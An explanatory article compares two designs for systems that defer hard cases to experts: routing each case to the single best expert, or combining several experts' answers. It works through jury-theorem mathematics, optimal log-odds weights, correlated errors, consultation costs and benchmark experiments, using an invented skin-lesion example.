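# Routing each case to one expert versus combining several experts' opinions

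## Asking one expert or asking several

Some automated systems answer the easy cases themselves and pass the hard ones to an expert, who may be a person or another model. When several experts are available, the designer can have the system send each hard case to the one most likely to be right and use that expert's answer, or have it ask several experts and merge their answers into one.

Asking one expert and asking several can produce opposite diagnoses from the same image, even with the same doctors available. In an invented example, a classifier, which is a program that assigns a diagnosis to an image, examines a photograph of a skin lesion and gives melanoma a probability of 0.55 and a harmless mole 0.45. Three dermatologists are available. Judging by their records, Dr A is right about lesions like this one 70% of the time, Dr B 78% and Dr C 74%. The first design, single-expert routing,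 sends the image to Dr B, who calls it melanoma, so the system reports melanoma. The second design sends the image to all three and takes the majority opinion. Drs A and C both call it a mole, so the system reports a mole.

### How a system learns to defer

Learning to defer means training a system to decide, for each case, whether to answer itself or pass the case to an expert. It grew out of work on classifiers that may decline to answer, which Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, trace back at least to Chow in 1957. In that earlier work, declining carries a fixed penalty or no explicit penalty. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, object that a fixed penalty ignores the quality of the expert who then handles the case. Learning to defer took its present form in 2018, when Madras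 and colleagues made the penalty depend on the expert's own decisions.

Such a system has two parts. The classifier produces an answer, and the router (the "rejector" in most of the literature) decides who answers. With a single expert the router faces a yes-or-no question. With several it must also pick one, and Verma and colleagues derive the rule that makes the fewest errors on average when all errors count the same:

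- if P(the classifier is correct | case) is higher than P(expert j is correct | case) for every expert j, the classifier answers;
- otherwise the case goes to the expert j with the highest P(expert j is correct | case).

For the lesion, the classifier's chance of being right (0.55) is lower than Dr B's (0.78), so Dr B gets the image. If the classifier had been 90% sure, and that confidence had been justified, the image would not have gone to any expert. An expert can beat even the best possible classifier because she may know things that the image does not contain. For example, she can feel the lesion or ask the patient how long it has been there.

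Verma and colleagues train both parts on past cases for which they have the true label and every expert's answer. The model computes one score for each possible diagnosis and one for each expert. Training raises the score of the true diagnosis and of each expert who got that case right. On a new case, the system picks the highest score and either reports that diagnosis or sends the case to that expert.

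All this depends on good estimates of how likely each expert is to be right. The softmax training objective normalises all the scores together, so its estimate for one expert depends on its estimates for the others and can even exceed 1. The one-vs-all objective estimates each expert's chance separately. Verma and colleagues compared the two with four simulated experts, one of whom always guessed at random while the other three improved from 20% to 95% accuracy on half of the image classes. As the three improved, the softmax router's error in estimating the guesser's accuracy grew almost in step, and it rated the guesser better than chance. The one-vs-all router estimated the guesser's accuracy well throughout.

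A larger pool of experts can also damage the classifier, even if the system never consults more than one of them on a case. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) show in *When More Experts Hurt* that a system with several experts has to learn which of them to trust, a problem that doesn't arise with a single expert, and that the classifier then underfits, meaning that it learns its own task badly. Their remedy uses the evidence during training to identify one reliable expert, which makes the problem close to the single-expert one.

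### What an opinion costs

The routing rule counts errors and nothing else, as if dermatologists worked for free. Mao and colleagues give a common form for the cost of passing a case to expert j:

cost of asking expert j = αⱼ × [expert j is wrong] + βⱼ

The bracket equals 1 if the expert's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, so αⱼ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The second term, βⱼ, is the consultation fee, which applies whether the answer is right or wrong. It can represent money, a doctor's time, delay or computing. A wrong answer from the classifier has a penalty of 1, so αⱼ is the weight of an expert's mistake relative to one of the classifier's. If every αⱼ is 1 and every fee is zero, the formula reduces to an error count and the routing rule is the same as the one above.

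The expected cost of asking expert j is αⱼ × (1 − pⱼ) + βⱼ, where pⱼ is the chance that she is right about this case. Suppose a misdiagnosis costs 1 whoever makes it, and an opinion costs 0.05. The expected cost is 0.45 if the classifier answers and 0.22 + 0.05 = 0.27 if Dr B does, so she still gets the image. If her fee were 0.25, her expected cost would be 0.47, and the classifier should answer instead. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) states that, in general, a consultation is worthwhile when it is expected to reduce the loss by more than the fee. Fees can also change which expert gets the case. If Dr C charges nothing, her expected cost of 0.26 is lower than Dr B's 0.27, so she gets the case even though Dr B is the better diagnostician.

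Giving every wrong answer the same penalty is crude for medicine, where missing a melanoma is much worse than removing a harmless mole. Mao and colleagues assume only that the penalty is bounded. It can vary with the case and the true label, so a designer can set a higher penalty for a missed cancer.

The system can also consult a committee, a set of experts whose answers it combines. The cost then naturally becomes the sum of every member's fee and a single penalty for the combined answer. Three dermatologists at 0.05 each cost 0.15 in fees. To beat Dr B alone, who has a total cost of 0.27 and is wrong 22% of the time, their combined answer must be wrong less than 12% of the time. The two extra opinions must therefore lower the error rate by more than ten percentage points, or by more than two if the fee is 0.01. *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025) also uses penalties and fees, but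 it attaches both a penalty and a fixed consultation cost to each of the k highest-scoring options, where an option may be an expert or one of the classifier's own labels.

### From one expert to many

Single-expert routing discards the classifier's opinion as soon as it hands over the case. The smallest change is to combine one expert's opinion with the model's. Montreuil and colleagues do this for numerical predictions. Their example is a weather model that tracks daily changes in temperature but consistently forecasts too high. If its forecast is always exactly two degrees too high, its squared error is 4 every day, and a router that must use the forecast unchanged may well not select it. Subtracting two degrees removes the error. Their system chooses an expert and a correction rule before paying for the answer, then adjusts the answer according to its gap from the system's own prediction.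 On four test streams, a version with a cubic correction had a lower total cost, including fees, than seven methods that used the experts' answers unchanged. However, the system is told the true outcome after every round, which is realistic for temperature forecasts but much less so for lesions, since a clinic rarely learns the true diagnosis of every mole it leaves alone.

The next step is a fixed committee, in which the same experts see every deferred case. The router no longer needs information about each expert's strengths, but the system now needs an aggregation rule to turn several answers into one. The simplest rule is the majority vote. *Decision Templates for Multiple Classifier Fusion* (Kuncheva, Bezdek and Duin, 2001) defines it as choosing the label that the most members give, with ties broken at random. Strictly, this is a plurality vote, since with three or more possible labels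 the winner may have less than half the votes. It needs no training and ignores differences in the experts' skill.

A weighted vote takes the experts' accuracies into account. Each expert's answer has a weight, and the label with the largest total weight wins. If the weights are the accuracies, Drs A and C still outvote Dr B when they agree against her, by 0.70 + 0.74 = 1.44 to 0.78. For Dr B to outvote them, her weight would have to exceed their combined weight, and the committee would then give the same answer as Dr B alone in every case.

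More elaborate rules use the experts' past records. The "naive Bayes" rule that Kuncheva and colleagues describe estimates how probable each true label is given each answer an expert might give, then multiplies these probabilities across the experts. If Dr A calls melanoma far too often, her "melanoma" moves the result less than her "mole" does, which a single weight per doctor cannot do. The rule is called naive because it treats the experts as independent. Behavior-Knowledge Space drops that assumption. It keeps a table with one cell for every combination of answers and looks up which true label was most common in past cases with that combination. The table grows fast. Three doctors choosing among seven diagnoses need 7³ = 343 cells, many of which may stay empty.

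The choice of combination rule matters even more when the members give degrees of support instead of bare labels. In an example from Kuncheva and colleagues with five classifiers and three classes, averaging the support puts the case in class 2, while taking the product, minimum or maximum puts it in class 3. One classifier gave class 2 no support, so the product for that class is zero however strongly the others support it.

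A committee's members can change from case to case. Verma and colleagues report that Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021) let a system pass a case to any set made up of experts, the model or both. With three dermatologists and one classifier, there are 2⁴ = 16 such sets, counting the empty one. Verma and colleagues' own method also picks a committee for each case, and the committee's size depends on the router's estimates of who is likely to be right.

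The last design lets the committee grow until the answer is settled. The system might ask two dermatologists about every doubtful lesion, stop if they agree, and ask a third only if they differ. The third opinion cannot change the majority once two agree, so the result is always the same as a vote of all three. If the first two disagree on a fifth of the cases, the system needs 2.2 opinions on average instead of 3, and at 0.05 an opinion the average fee falls from 0.15 to 0.11. The drawback is delay, because the third doctor cannot start until the other two have finished. Both this design and a per-case committee of varying size are forms of adaptive consultation, in which the number of experts differs from case to case. A router that picks the whole committee in advance can use only the image, whereas a system that grows the committee can also use the answers as they come in.

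Verma and colleagues argue that asking one expert makes sense when each query is a separate expense, such as a consulting fee. They favor asking several when the main drawback of deferring is that the process is no longer automatic. Once the system defers at all, consulting more experts adds almost no burden because it can message them all at the same time.

Extra opinions cost almost nothing only from the sender's point of view. Sending the image to three dermatologists at once is no more work than sending it to one, but it takes three doctors' time, and somebody pays for that. Even if the opinions of Drs A and C are free, they are worth having only if the combined answer is right more often than Dr B's. That depends heavily on error correlation, the tendency of experts to be wrong on the same cases.

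### Selection and fusion in pattern recognition

Pattern recognition researchers had already faced the same choice with pools of classifiers instead of doctors, and they called the two designs selection and fusion. Kuncheva and colleagues explain that in selection, each classifier is treated as an expert in some region of the space of possible inputs, and the one responsible for the region around a new case gets the most weight, often all of it. In fusion, every classifier covers the whole space and the system combines their outputs. The textbook chapter *Classifier Selection* credits Dasarathy and Sheela with the 1979 idea of using different classifiers for different inputs. They used a simple linear classifier for most of the space and switched to a nearest-neighbour method, which labels a case by the known cases most like it, in the region of conflict.

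Woods, Kegelmeyer and Bowyer (1997), in *Combination of multiple classifiers using local accuracy estimates*, estimated each classifier's accuracy in a small region around the case being classified. They reported favourable results against some other ways of combining classifiers on five real data sets. Their estimate serves the same purpose as P(expert j is correct | case) in the routing rule. However, a small region contains few cases, so a classifier may look best there by luck.

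Kuncheva (2002), in *Switching between selection and fusion in combining classifiers*, addresses that weakness by using selection where one classifier strongly dominates the others and fusion everywhere else. Kuncheva and Rodríguez, in *Classifier Ensembles with A Random Linear Oracle*, explain that the system uses the whole pool if the nominated classifier's lead over the rest is not statistically significant. This is adaptive consultation with only two sizes, one and all. In the lesion example, the system would test whether the difference between Dr B's 78% and Dr C's 74% is significant. With 200 past cases each, it would not be, and the image would go to all three doctors.

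A simpler alternative to selecting a classifier for each case is to use the best overall classifier for every case. Dzeroski and Zenko (2002), in *Is Combining Classifiers Better than Selecting the Best One*, compared this approach with stacking, a form of fusion in which another model learns to combine the classifiers' outputs. The existing stacking methods did at best about as well as the single classifier that performed best in cross-validation, which repeatedly tests classifiers on held-out parts of the data. Dzeroski and Zenko's new stacking method, which used a different kind of combining model, clearly beat both.

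## What probability theory says about voting and picking the best

Dzeroski and Zenko needed experiments to compare combining classifiers with choosing the best one, because nobody could say in advance how accurate the classifiers would be or how often they would be wrong on the same cases. When both are known, the comparison can be calculated. Most of the theory concerns questions with two possible answers, such as melanoma or mole, and it began with the study of juries.

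### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, showed that a majority can be more reliable than any of its members. Suppose that each member of a group is right with the same probability p. If p is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right the larger the group, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If p is below one half, a larger group does worse, and its accuracy approaches zero. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, list the assumptions:

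- the members' choices are independent, so one member's error makes another's neither more nor less likely;
- all members are equally accurate;
- the group decides by simple majority;
- there are exactly two answers, and only one is correct;
- before anyone votes, the two answers are equally likely to be correct.

For an odd number n of voters, the majority is right if at least (n + 1)/2 of them are, which has the probability

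P = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. With three experts at 0.75, all three are right with probability 0.75³ = 0.422, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.422, so the majority scores 0.844. Five such experts score 0.896 and seven score 0.929. The first two extra opinions add 9.4 percentage points, the next two 5.3 and the two after that 3.3.

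A system with a router violates the second assumption by design, since there would be no point in choosing between equally good experts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, unequal competence is the main threat to the idea that larger groups decide better. Adding a weaker member gives the group another chance to outvote a mistake but lowers its average accuracy, and either effect can be larger.

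### When the best expert beats the majority

Suppose three experts judge independently, one of them right 90% of the time and the other two right 70% of the time. Their majority vote is right when the best expert and at least one colleague are right, or when the best expert is wrong and both colleagues are right. Its accuracy is therefore 0.90 × (1 − 0.30²) + 0.10 × 0.70² = 0.868, which is worse than asking the best expert alone. With accuracies of 0.80, 0.75 and 0.75, the same calculation gives 0.8625, which is about six percentage points better than the best expert.

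There is a quick test for three experts. The majority and the best expert give different answers only when the other two agree with each other and disagree with him. The chance that he is right in such a case is p₁(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃), and the chance that they are right is (1 − p₁)p₂p₃. Dividing one by the other gives a condition that appears in Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*. The best expert does better alone if

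p₁/(1 − p₁) > p₂/(1 − p₂) × p₃/(1 − p₃).

An expert's odds of being right are his accuracy divided by one minus his accuracy. An expert with an accuracy of 0.90 has odds of 9. Two colleagues at 0.70 have odds of 2.33 each, or 5.44 multiplied together, so they should not overrule him when they both disagree with him. If his accuracy were 0.80, his odds would be only 4, and they should overrule him. The threshold for two colleagues at 0.70 is an accuracy of about 0.845.

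The three dermatologists, Drs A, B and C, have accuracies of 0.70, 0.78 and 0.74, which are close enough for a vote to help. Dr B's odds of being right are 3.5, while those of Drs A and C multiply to 6.6. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 83.3% of the time, compared with 78% for Dr B alone. In the disputed case, where A and C call the lesion a mole and B calls it melanoma, the odds favour the mole by 6.6 to 3.5. The majority's answer is therefore the better choice, but it has only about a 65% chance of being right.

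### The best weights for independent experts

A weighted vote can do better than both the majority and the best expert, if the weights are right. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, found the best ones for independent experts of known accuracy, and Shapley proved the same result separately. Each expert's weight should be proportional to

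log(p/(1 − p)),

the logarithm of the odds that he is right.

The proof uses Bayes' rule. Suppose some experts say "melanoma" and the rest say "mole". If the lesion is a melanoma, the first group is right and the second wrong, so the probability of this pattern of answers is the product of p for everyone in the first group and 1 − p for everyone in the second. If the lesion is a mole, p and 1 − p switch places. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the product of the odds p/(1 − p) for everyone who said "melanoma", divided by the same product for everyone who said "mole". If both diagnoses were equally likely beforehand, this ratio is the odds that the lesion is a melanoma, so the system should report melanoma whenever the ratio is above 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the comparison becomes a weighted vote in which each expert's weight is the logarithm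 of their odds. This vote picks the more probable answer for every pattern, so no other rule can be right more often.

An expert who guesses gets a weight of zero, and one who is wrong more often than right gets a negative weight, so his "mole" counts towards melanoma. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, note that an expert's weight depends only on his own accuracy, not on who else is in the group. His power to decide the outcome does depend on his colleagues, and he may decide every case if they are weak but none if they are strong.

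Accuracy is a poor weight because it understates the difference between good and very good experts. With weights of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.70, the two weaker experts outvote the strong one by 1.40 to 0.90, so the result is the same as a simple majority vote, the losing rule in the first example. If each weight is instead the natural logarithm of the expert's odds of being right, the weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85. The strong expert then outweighs the other two by 2.20 to 1.70, so the best vote always gives the same answer as the best expert.

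The weighted vote comes into its own when there are more colleagues. Suppose that one expert is right 90% of the time and four are right 70% of the time. A simple majority of the five scores 0.890, and the best expert alone scores 0.900. In the weighted vote he has 2.20 and each colleague 0.85. Three colleagues have 2.54 between them, which is less than the 3.04 of the best expert and the fourth colleague together. All four have 3.39, which is more than his 2.20. So the four overrule him only when they are unanimous, and the accuracy is

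0.90 × (1 − 0.30⁴) + 0.10 × 0.70⁴ = 0.917.

They all disagree with him in only 3% of cases, but they are then right 77% of the time. Shapley and Grofman give a similar example with two experts whose accuracy is 0.90 and three whose accuracy is 0.60. Either of the strong experts alone scores 0.900, a majority vote 0.877 and a weighted vote 0.927. In the weighted vote, the two strong experts decide whenever they agree, and the three weak ones decide only when they don't.

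How often the best voting rule is to follow one expert depends on how widely skill varies. *The Optimality of the Expert and Majority Rules Under Exponentially Distributed Competence* (Sapir, 1998) assumes that experts' log-odds of being correct follow an exponential distribution, in which modest skill is common and great skill rare. With three experts, following the best one is optimal 75% of the time and a simple majority the other 25%. With five, the best expert should decide alone in 31% of groups, and a simple majority is optimal in only 1%. In most of the remaining groups, some members should get more votes than others. Sapir also reports earlier figures of 20% for the single expert and 2% for the majority when accuracies are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. These percentages count how often each rule is best, and a rule that isn't best may still perform nearly as well.

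The weighting must also account for the probability the system assigned to each diagnosis before consulting the doctors, and for some errors being more serious than others. If the classifier gives melanoma a probability of 0.55, its odds of 0.55/0.45 enter the ratio like another expert's, provided its errors are independent of the doctors'. If missing a melanoma is ten times as bad as removing a harmless mole, the system should report a mole only when the odds in its favour exceed 10 to 1. Without the classifier, the opinions of Drs A and C against Dr B give odds of less than 2 to 1 for a mole, so the system should report melanoma even though a mole is more probable. The odds pass 10 to 1 only if all three doctors agree on a mole, which brings them to 23 to 1.

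### Experts who err together

All these figures assume independent errors. Three independent experts, each with an accuracy of 0.75, reach 0.844 by majority vote. Suppose instead that all three give the same answer on half the cases, perhaps because they learned the same rule of thumb, and judge independently on the other half. On the first half the committee is no better than one expert, so its overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.844 = 0.797. This halves the gain from voting, although each expert is as accurate as before.

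Keeping experts from influencing one another does not make their judgments statistically independent, a distinction the Stanford Encyclopedia entry draws. A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but they still tend to err together if they share evidence, concepts, methods or working conditions. Three dermatologists who have never met may all misread the same badly lit photograph, and language models trained on much of the same text may share mistakes.

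Common causes also limit how accurate a large committee can be. Suppose that 90% of photographs are ordinary, and each doctor reads them correctly with probability 0.80, while 10% are misleading, and each doctor reads those correctly with probability 0.20. Given the type of photograph, the doctors err independently. One doctor is right 74% of the time and a majority of three about 82%. Adding doctors brings the committee's accuracy closer to 100% on ordinary photographs and closer to zero on misleading ones, so its overall accuracy cannot exceed 90%. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the general result that a very large group's accuracy approaches the probability that the facts point the right way, plus half the probability that they point neither way.

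The usual measure of error correlation is a coefficient that is 0 for two independent experts, 1 for two equally accurate experts who are always right or wrong together, and negative for experts who tend to fail on different cases. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) reports Ladha's 1992 finding that both parts of Condorcet's theorem still hold if the average correlation stays below a bound, which gets tighter as the group gets larger. The group's accuracy rises with its members' accuracy and falls with positive correlation between them. In the example of the misleading photographs, the correlation between any two doctors is about 0.17 regardless of the group's size, so the 90% ceiling does not contradict Ladha's result.

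The average correlation is still not enough to say how well a committee will do. In the example where three experts gave the same answer on half the cases, the correlation between any two of them is 0.5. Kaniovski works out two other ways in which equally accurate voters can have a given correlation, and with three experts at 0.75 and a correlation of 0.5 they lead to very different results:

| Three experts at 0.75 | All right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority right |
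|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 42% | 42% | 14% | 2% | 0.844 |
| Same answer on half the cases | 59% | 21% | 7% | 13% | 0.797 |
| Kaniovski's first theorem | 63% | 7% | 21% | 9% | 0.703 |
| Kaniovski's second theorem | 56% | 28% | 0% | 16% | 0.844 |

The first theorem uses a formula from Bahadur that allows for correlation between pairs and sets all higher-order correlation to zero. In that row, whenever the committee splits two to one, the lone dissenter is right three times as often as the pair, so the majority is less accurate than a single expert. For three experts, this formula makes voting harmful whenever the correlation is above one third, at any accuracy between 0.5 and 1 for which the formula yields valid probabilities. Adding experts can keep making the result worse until the group reaches a certain size, after which it starts to help. Under the second theorem, the same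 correlation does not harm the majority. A designer who has measured only each expert's accuracy and the correlation between pairs can't tell these cases apart, and also needs to check how often the majority was right in past cases where the experts split.

For numerical estimates there is a simpler rule of thumb. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* gives a formula for how many independent experts a correlated group is worth. A group of J equally accurate experts, each pair with correlation ρ, is worth

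J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, three experts are worth 1.5 and ten are worth 1.8. No number of them is ever worth more than 2, because the formula approaches 1/ρ as the group grows. The third opinion from such a group is already worth much less than its fee suggests.

Nitzan and Paroush's 1984 paper shows that a group using the best rule never gains when some members adjust their votes to the views of others, because copying only throws information away. But copying can help a group that is stuck with a poor rule. In the example of three experts with accuracies of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.70, a simple majority has an accuracy of 0.868. If the two weaker experts copy the strong one, the majority always agrees with him, and its accuracy rises to 0.900.

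Experts whose mistakes fall on different cases can do better as a group than independent ones. Shapley and Grofman imagine three voters. On any given question, exactly one of them is sure to be wrong, though nobody knows which, and each of the other two is right with some high probability. If that probability is 0.9, each voter is right 60% of the time overall. The majority is right whenever the two fallible voters are both right, which is 0.9² = 81% of the time, compared with 65% for three independent voters who are each right 60% of the time. If all three agree, they must be wrong, because one of them always is, so the group should do the opposite of what they recommend.

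Shapley and Grofman suggest sorting experts who resemble one another into blocs, settling each bloc's answer first, and then treating each bloc as one voter. Suppose that five experts are each right 75% of the time, but three of them trained together and always agree. A simple majority of the five always matches those three, so it is also right 75% of the time. Counting the three as one voter leaves three independent votes, and their majority is right 84.4% of the time.

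### Specialists

Weights based on overall accuracy ignore the fact that different experts are good at different cases, which is one of the main reasons to use a router. Suppose that for each lesion, one of three doctors is a specialist who is right 95% of the time, while the other two are right 60% of the time. If all three vote, the majority is right with probability 0.95 × (1 − 0.40²) + 0.05 × 0.60² = 0.816, compared with 0.95 for a router that always picks the specialist.

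A real router sometimes picks the wrong doctor. If it picks the specialist in a fraction q of cases, its accuracy is 0.95q + 0.60(1 − q), which is higher than the majority vote's 0.816 when q is above 0.216/0.35, or about 62%. A router that chooses at random picks the specialist a third of the time, so its accuracy is only 0.717. One that picks the specialist 80% of the time has an accuracy of 0.88.

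The router cannot learn to do this from each doctor's overall record. If each of the three is the specialist for a third of the lesions, they all have an overall accuracy of 0.717, so a vote weighted by those records gives them equal weights. Their differences appear only in estimates for each kind of case, such as P(expert j is correct | case) in Verma and colleagues' rule.

A combiner can also use the router's guess about which doctor is the specialist. It should follow that doctor if the guess is right more than 62% of the time, and follow the majority if it is right less often. It therefore does as well as the better of the two designs at every level of router skill, but above 62% it collects two opinions that never change the answer.

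### Why an ideal combiner never loses to an ideal router

The specialist example is one case of a general result. A combiner that receives the case and every expert's answer can copy any router by giving all the weight to the expert the router would pick. Every routing rule is therefore also a combining rule, so the best combining rule is at least as accurate as the best routing rule. In Shapley and Grofman's example of three voters with accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the best weights can be written as 0, 0 and 1, so the best way to vote is to follow the third voter alone.

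This argument holds even when the experts' errors are correlated and there are more than two possible answers. It requires the combiner to know the probability of each answer given all the experts' opinions, and it leaves out the fees and delays of consulting them. The only reasons to route are therefore those fees and delays, and errors in the estimated weights.

Small mistakes in the weights often do no harm, because many different sets of weights lead to the same decisions. In the example with one expert at 0.90 and four at 0.70, the best expert should have 2.6 times the weight of each colleague, but any ratio between 2 and 4 gives the same result in every case. Larger mistakes can reduce accuracy. If the system estimates the best expert's accuracy at 0.80, the ratio drops to 1.6, the vote becomes a simple majority, and accuracy falls from 0.917 to 0.890, which is below the best expert's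 own 0.900. A router with the same wrong estimate still picks the best expert, because 0.80 is higher than 0.70. Routing requires only the correct order of the experts, while combining also requires a rough estimate of how far apart their accuracies are.

Short records make the weights unreliable for experts who appear very accurate. An expert who was right in all of his first 20 cases has an estimated accuracy of 100%, which makes his weight, log(p/(1 − p)), infinite, so he decides every case from then on. Someone whose true accuracy is 90% has about a 12% chance of getting all 20 right. Pulling extreme accuracy estimates towards the average prevents infinite weights.

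Correlation makes estimation much harder. Fully describing how n experts answer a yes/no question takes their n accuracies and, by Kaniovski's count, another 2ⁿ − n − 1 correlation coefficients, because groups of three or more can be correlated in ways that pairwise correlations don't capture. This makes 31 numbers for five experts and 1,023 for ten. A router needs only ten accuracies for ten experts, or ten for each kind of case. The tables in Behavior-Knowledge Space grow so fast for the same reason. A clinic with a few hundred past cases may therefore have too little data to estimate the ideal combiner, even though it would perform better in theory.

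The true diagnoses may be missing too. Grofman and colleagues describe a theorem by Feld for estimating each voter's accuracy without knowing the correct answers, from how often he agrees with the majority of his group. A voter's accuracy exceeds one half in proportion to how far his rate of agreement exceeds one half. But the theorem assumes that voters are independent. Three doctors who share a mistaken rule will often agree with one another, so the method will overestimate their accuracy.

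### Averaging a few of the best

A compromise between trusting one expert and weighting everyone is to give equal weight to the few best judges, which requires only a rough ranking. Mannes, Soll and Larrick (2014), in *The wisdom of select crowds*, apply this to numerical judgements such as next quarter's unemployment rate. They start from the finding that the average of many people's estimates is typically more accurate than most of the individual estimates, and often more accurate than the estimate of the person who seems most knowledgeable. In an earlier manuscript, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), they argue for well-chosen groups of three to six experts.

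Suppose that six forecasters make independent errors with no consistent bias, and that their average squared errors are 1, 1.5, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Averaging the forecasts of k of them gives a squared error equal to the sum of their individual squared errors divided by k². This is 1 for the best forecaster alone, 0.63 for the best two, 0.50 for the best three, 0.53 for the best four and 0.90 for all six. Going from one forecaster to three halves the error, and adding the other three undoes most of that benefit. Averaging the top three also doesn't require ranking them correctly against each other. Mistaking the second-best forecaster for the best raises the error of a single-expert system from 1 to 1.5, but doesn't change the average of the top three.

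Something similar works for yes/no questions. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* defines a restricted majority as a simple majority among some of the most competent members. Suppose five independent experts are right 85%, 80%, 80%, 60% and 55% of the time. The best expert alone is right 85.0% of the time, a majority of all five 87.3%, and a majority of the top three 91.2%. Even the best weighting of all five can't beat 91.2%, because the combined weight of the last two experts is too small to change any decision. In Sapir's random groups of five, a majority of the top three is the optimal rule 16% of the time, compared with 1% for a majority of all five.

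The top judges still have to be identified in advance. In *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*, Goldstein, McAfee and Suri ask whether this is possible in a large prediction contest where both skill and luck affect the results. When luck matters a lot, last season's leaders may have been mostly lucky, and a group chosen from them would then do little better than a randomly chosen group.

### When extra opinions pay for themselves

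Extra opinions are worth buying if

gain in accuracy × cost of an error > added fees.

One expert at 0.80 is right 80% of the time, and a majority of three independent experts at 0.80 is right 89.6% of the time. The gain is 0.096 and the price is two more fees, so the extra opinions pay if an error costs more than 2/0.096, or about 21 fees. A misread lesion could easily cost that much. A wrongly sorted holiday photograph would not. Each further pair of experts costs the same and adds less:

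| Experts at 0.80 | Majority right | Gain from the last two | The last two pay if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.096 | 21 fees |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.046 | 43 fees |
| 7 | 0.967 | 0.025 | 81 fees |

Correlation between the experts' answers raises these thresholds. If the experts all give the same answer on half the cases, every gain in the table halves and every threshold doubles, so going from one expert to three is worthwhile only when an error costs more than about 42 times the fee for one expert. Asking the third expert only when the first two disagree lowers the threshold.

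A gap in skill between the experts raises the threshold much more. If one expert has an accuracy of 0.90 and the other four have 0.70, even the ideal weighted vote is only 1.7 percentage points more accurate than the best expert alone, and it requires four extra fees. An error would have to cost about 240 times one expert's fee before consulting the other four was worthwhile.

For the three dermatologists, the majority's 83.3% is 5.3 points higher than Dr B's 78%, so the two extra opinions are worth their fees when a misdiagnosis costs more than about 38 fees. At a fee of 0.05, a misdiagnosis costs 20 fees, so the system should send the image to Dr B alone. At a fee of 0.01, it costs 100 fees, so the system should ask all three. If the doctors give the same answer on half the cases, the gain can easily shrink by half, which raises the threshold to about 75 fees. At a fee of 0.01, asking all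 three would still be worthwhile, but by a much smaller margin.

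## Benchmark experiments on choosing which experts to combine

The calculations so far assumed that each expert's accuracy was known. A real system has to estimate it from past cases and then choose which experts to ask. Researchers test methods for this on public collections of images or texts with known labels. Few of these collections record several people's answers for each item, so most of the experiments use simulated experts.

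### Simulated experts

A simulated expert is a rule that turns the true label into an answer, typically the right label for some classes and a random one for the rest. In the skin-lesion tests by Verma and colleagues, one simulated dermatologist recognises 75% of melanomas and gets 15% of everything else right. They took their figures from published estimates that doctors diagnose melanoma correctly about 60% of the time with the naked eye and 75–84% of the time with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument. For galaxies and hate speech they had labels from real people, but they made most of their experts by adding errors to those labels, for instance by flipping 30% of them. Liu and colleagues simulated "dog experts" who each specialise in five breeds. Each expert correctly labels about 85% of photographs of those breeds and 75% of photographs of other dogs, and guesses at everything else.

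The simulations draw each expert's mistakes separately, so two experts who see the same photograph err independently. This leaves out most of the correlation between real experts' errors, which limits how accurate a vote among them can be.

Random guessing also helps a vote because it spreads the wrong answers across different classes. Suppose that two of five experts always know the answer and the other three guess among ten classes. The guessers outvote the other two only if all three pick the same wrong class, which happens 0.9% of the time. They force a tie 21.6% of the time. If the system breaks ties at random, the committee is right in 88% of cases. If a shared misconception led the three to always make the same guess, they would win every disagreement, and the committee would be right in only 10% of cases.

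The simulations also make routing easier, because they use experts whose skill depends only on the class of the image. A router can learn such sharply defined specialities from the image, but real experts seldom have them.

### Training the weights and the classifier together

Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi (2021), in *Towards Unbiased and Accurate Deferral to Multiple Experts*, built a system whose router gives every expert a weight between 0 and 1 for each case. The classifier gets a weight as well, as if it were one more expert. For a yes/no question, the system adds up the weights of the experts who said yes, then adds the classifier's weight times its probability of yes. It converts the total s into a probability,

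P(yes) = eˢ / (eˢ + e¹⁻ˢ),

which exceeds one half whenever s exceeds 0.5. Suppose that for the lesion in the earlier example Dr B has a weight of 0.4, and Dr A, Dr C and the classifier have 0.2 each. Dr B says melanoma, and the classifier gives melanoma a probability of 0.55, so the total is 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.51. The system reports melanoma by the narrowest of margins.

Training reduces the sum of two losses, one for the classifier's own mistakes and one for the mistakes of the combined answer. When a doctor calls a training lesion a melanoma, her weight for lesions of that kind goes up if she is right and down if the lesion is a mole. If she says "mole", her weight stays the same, because a "no" adds nothing to the total. An untrained classifier answers almost at random and would soon lose its weight, so the designer can give it a head start. If the head start is too long, though, training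 pushes the classifier to do well on every case, including those the experts should handle.

Keswani and colleagues show the benefit of joint training in an experiment with 1,000 invented points in three clusters. In the first cluster, a straight line separates the yes points from the no points. In the other two, the labels are random, but one expert knows all the labels in the second cluster and another knows all those in the third. Each expert guesses everywhere else. A classifier trained alone on all the points scored 67%, and the jointly trained system scored 100%.

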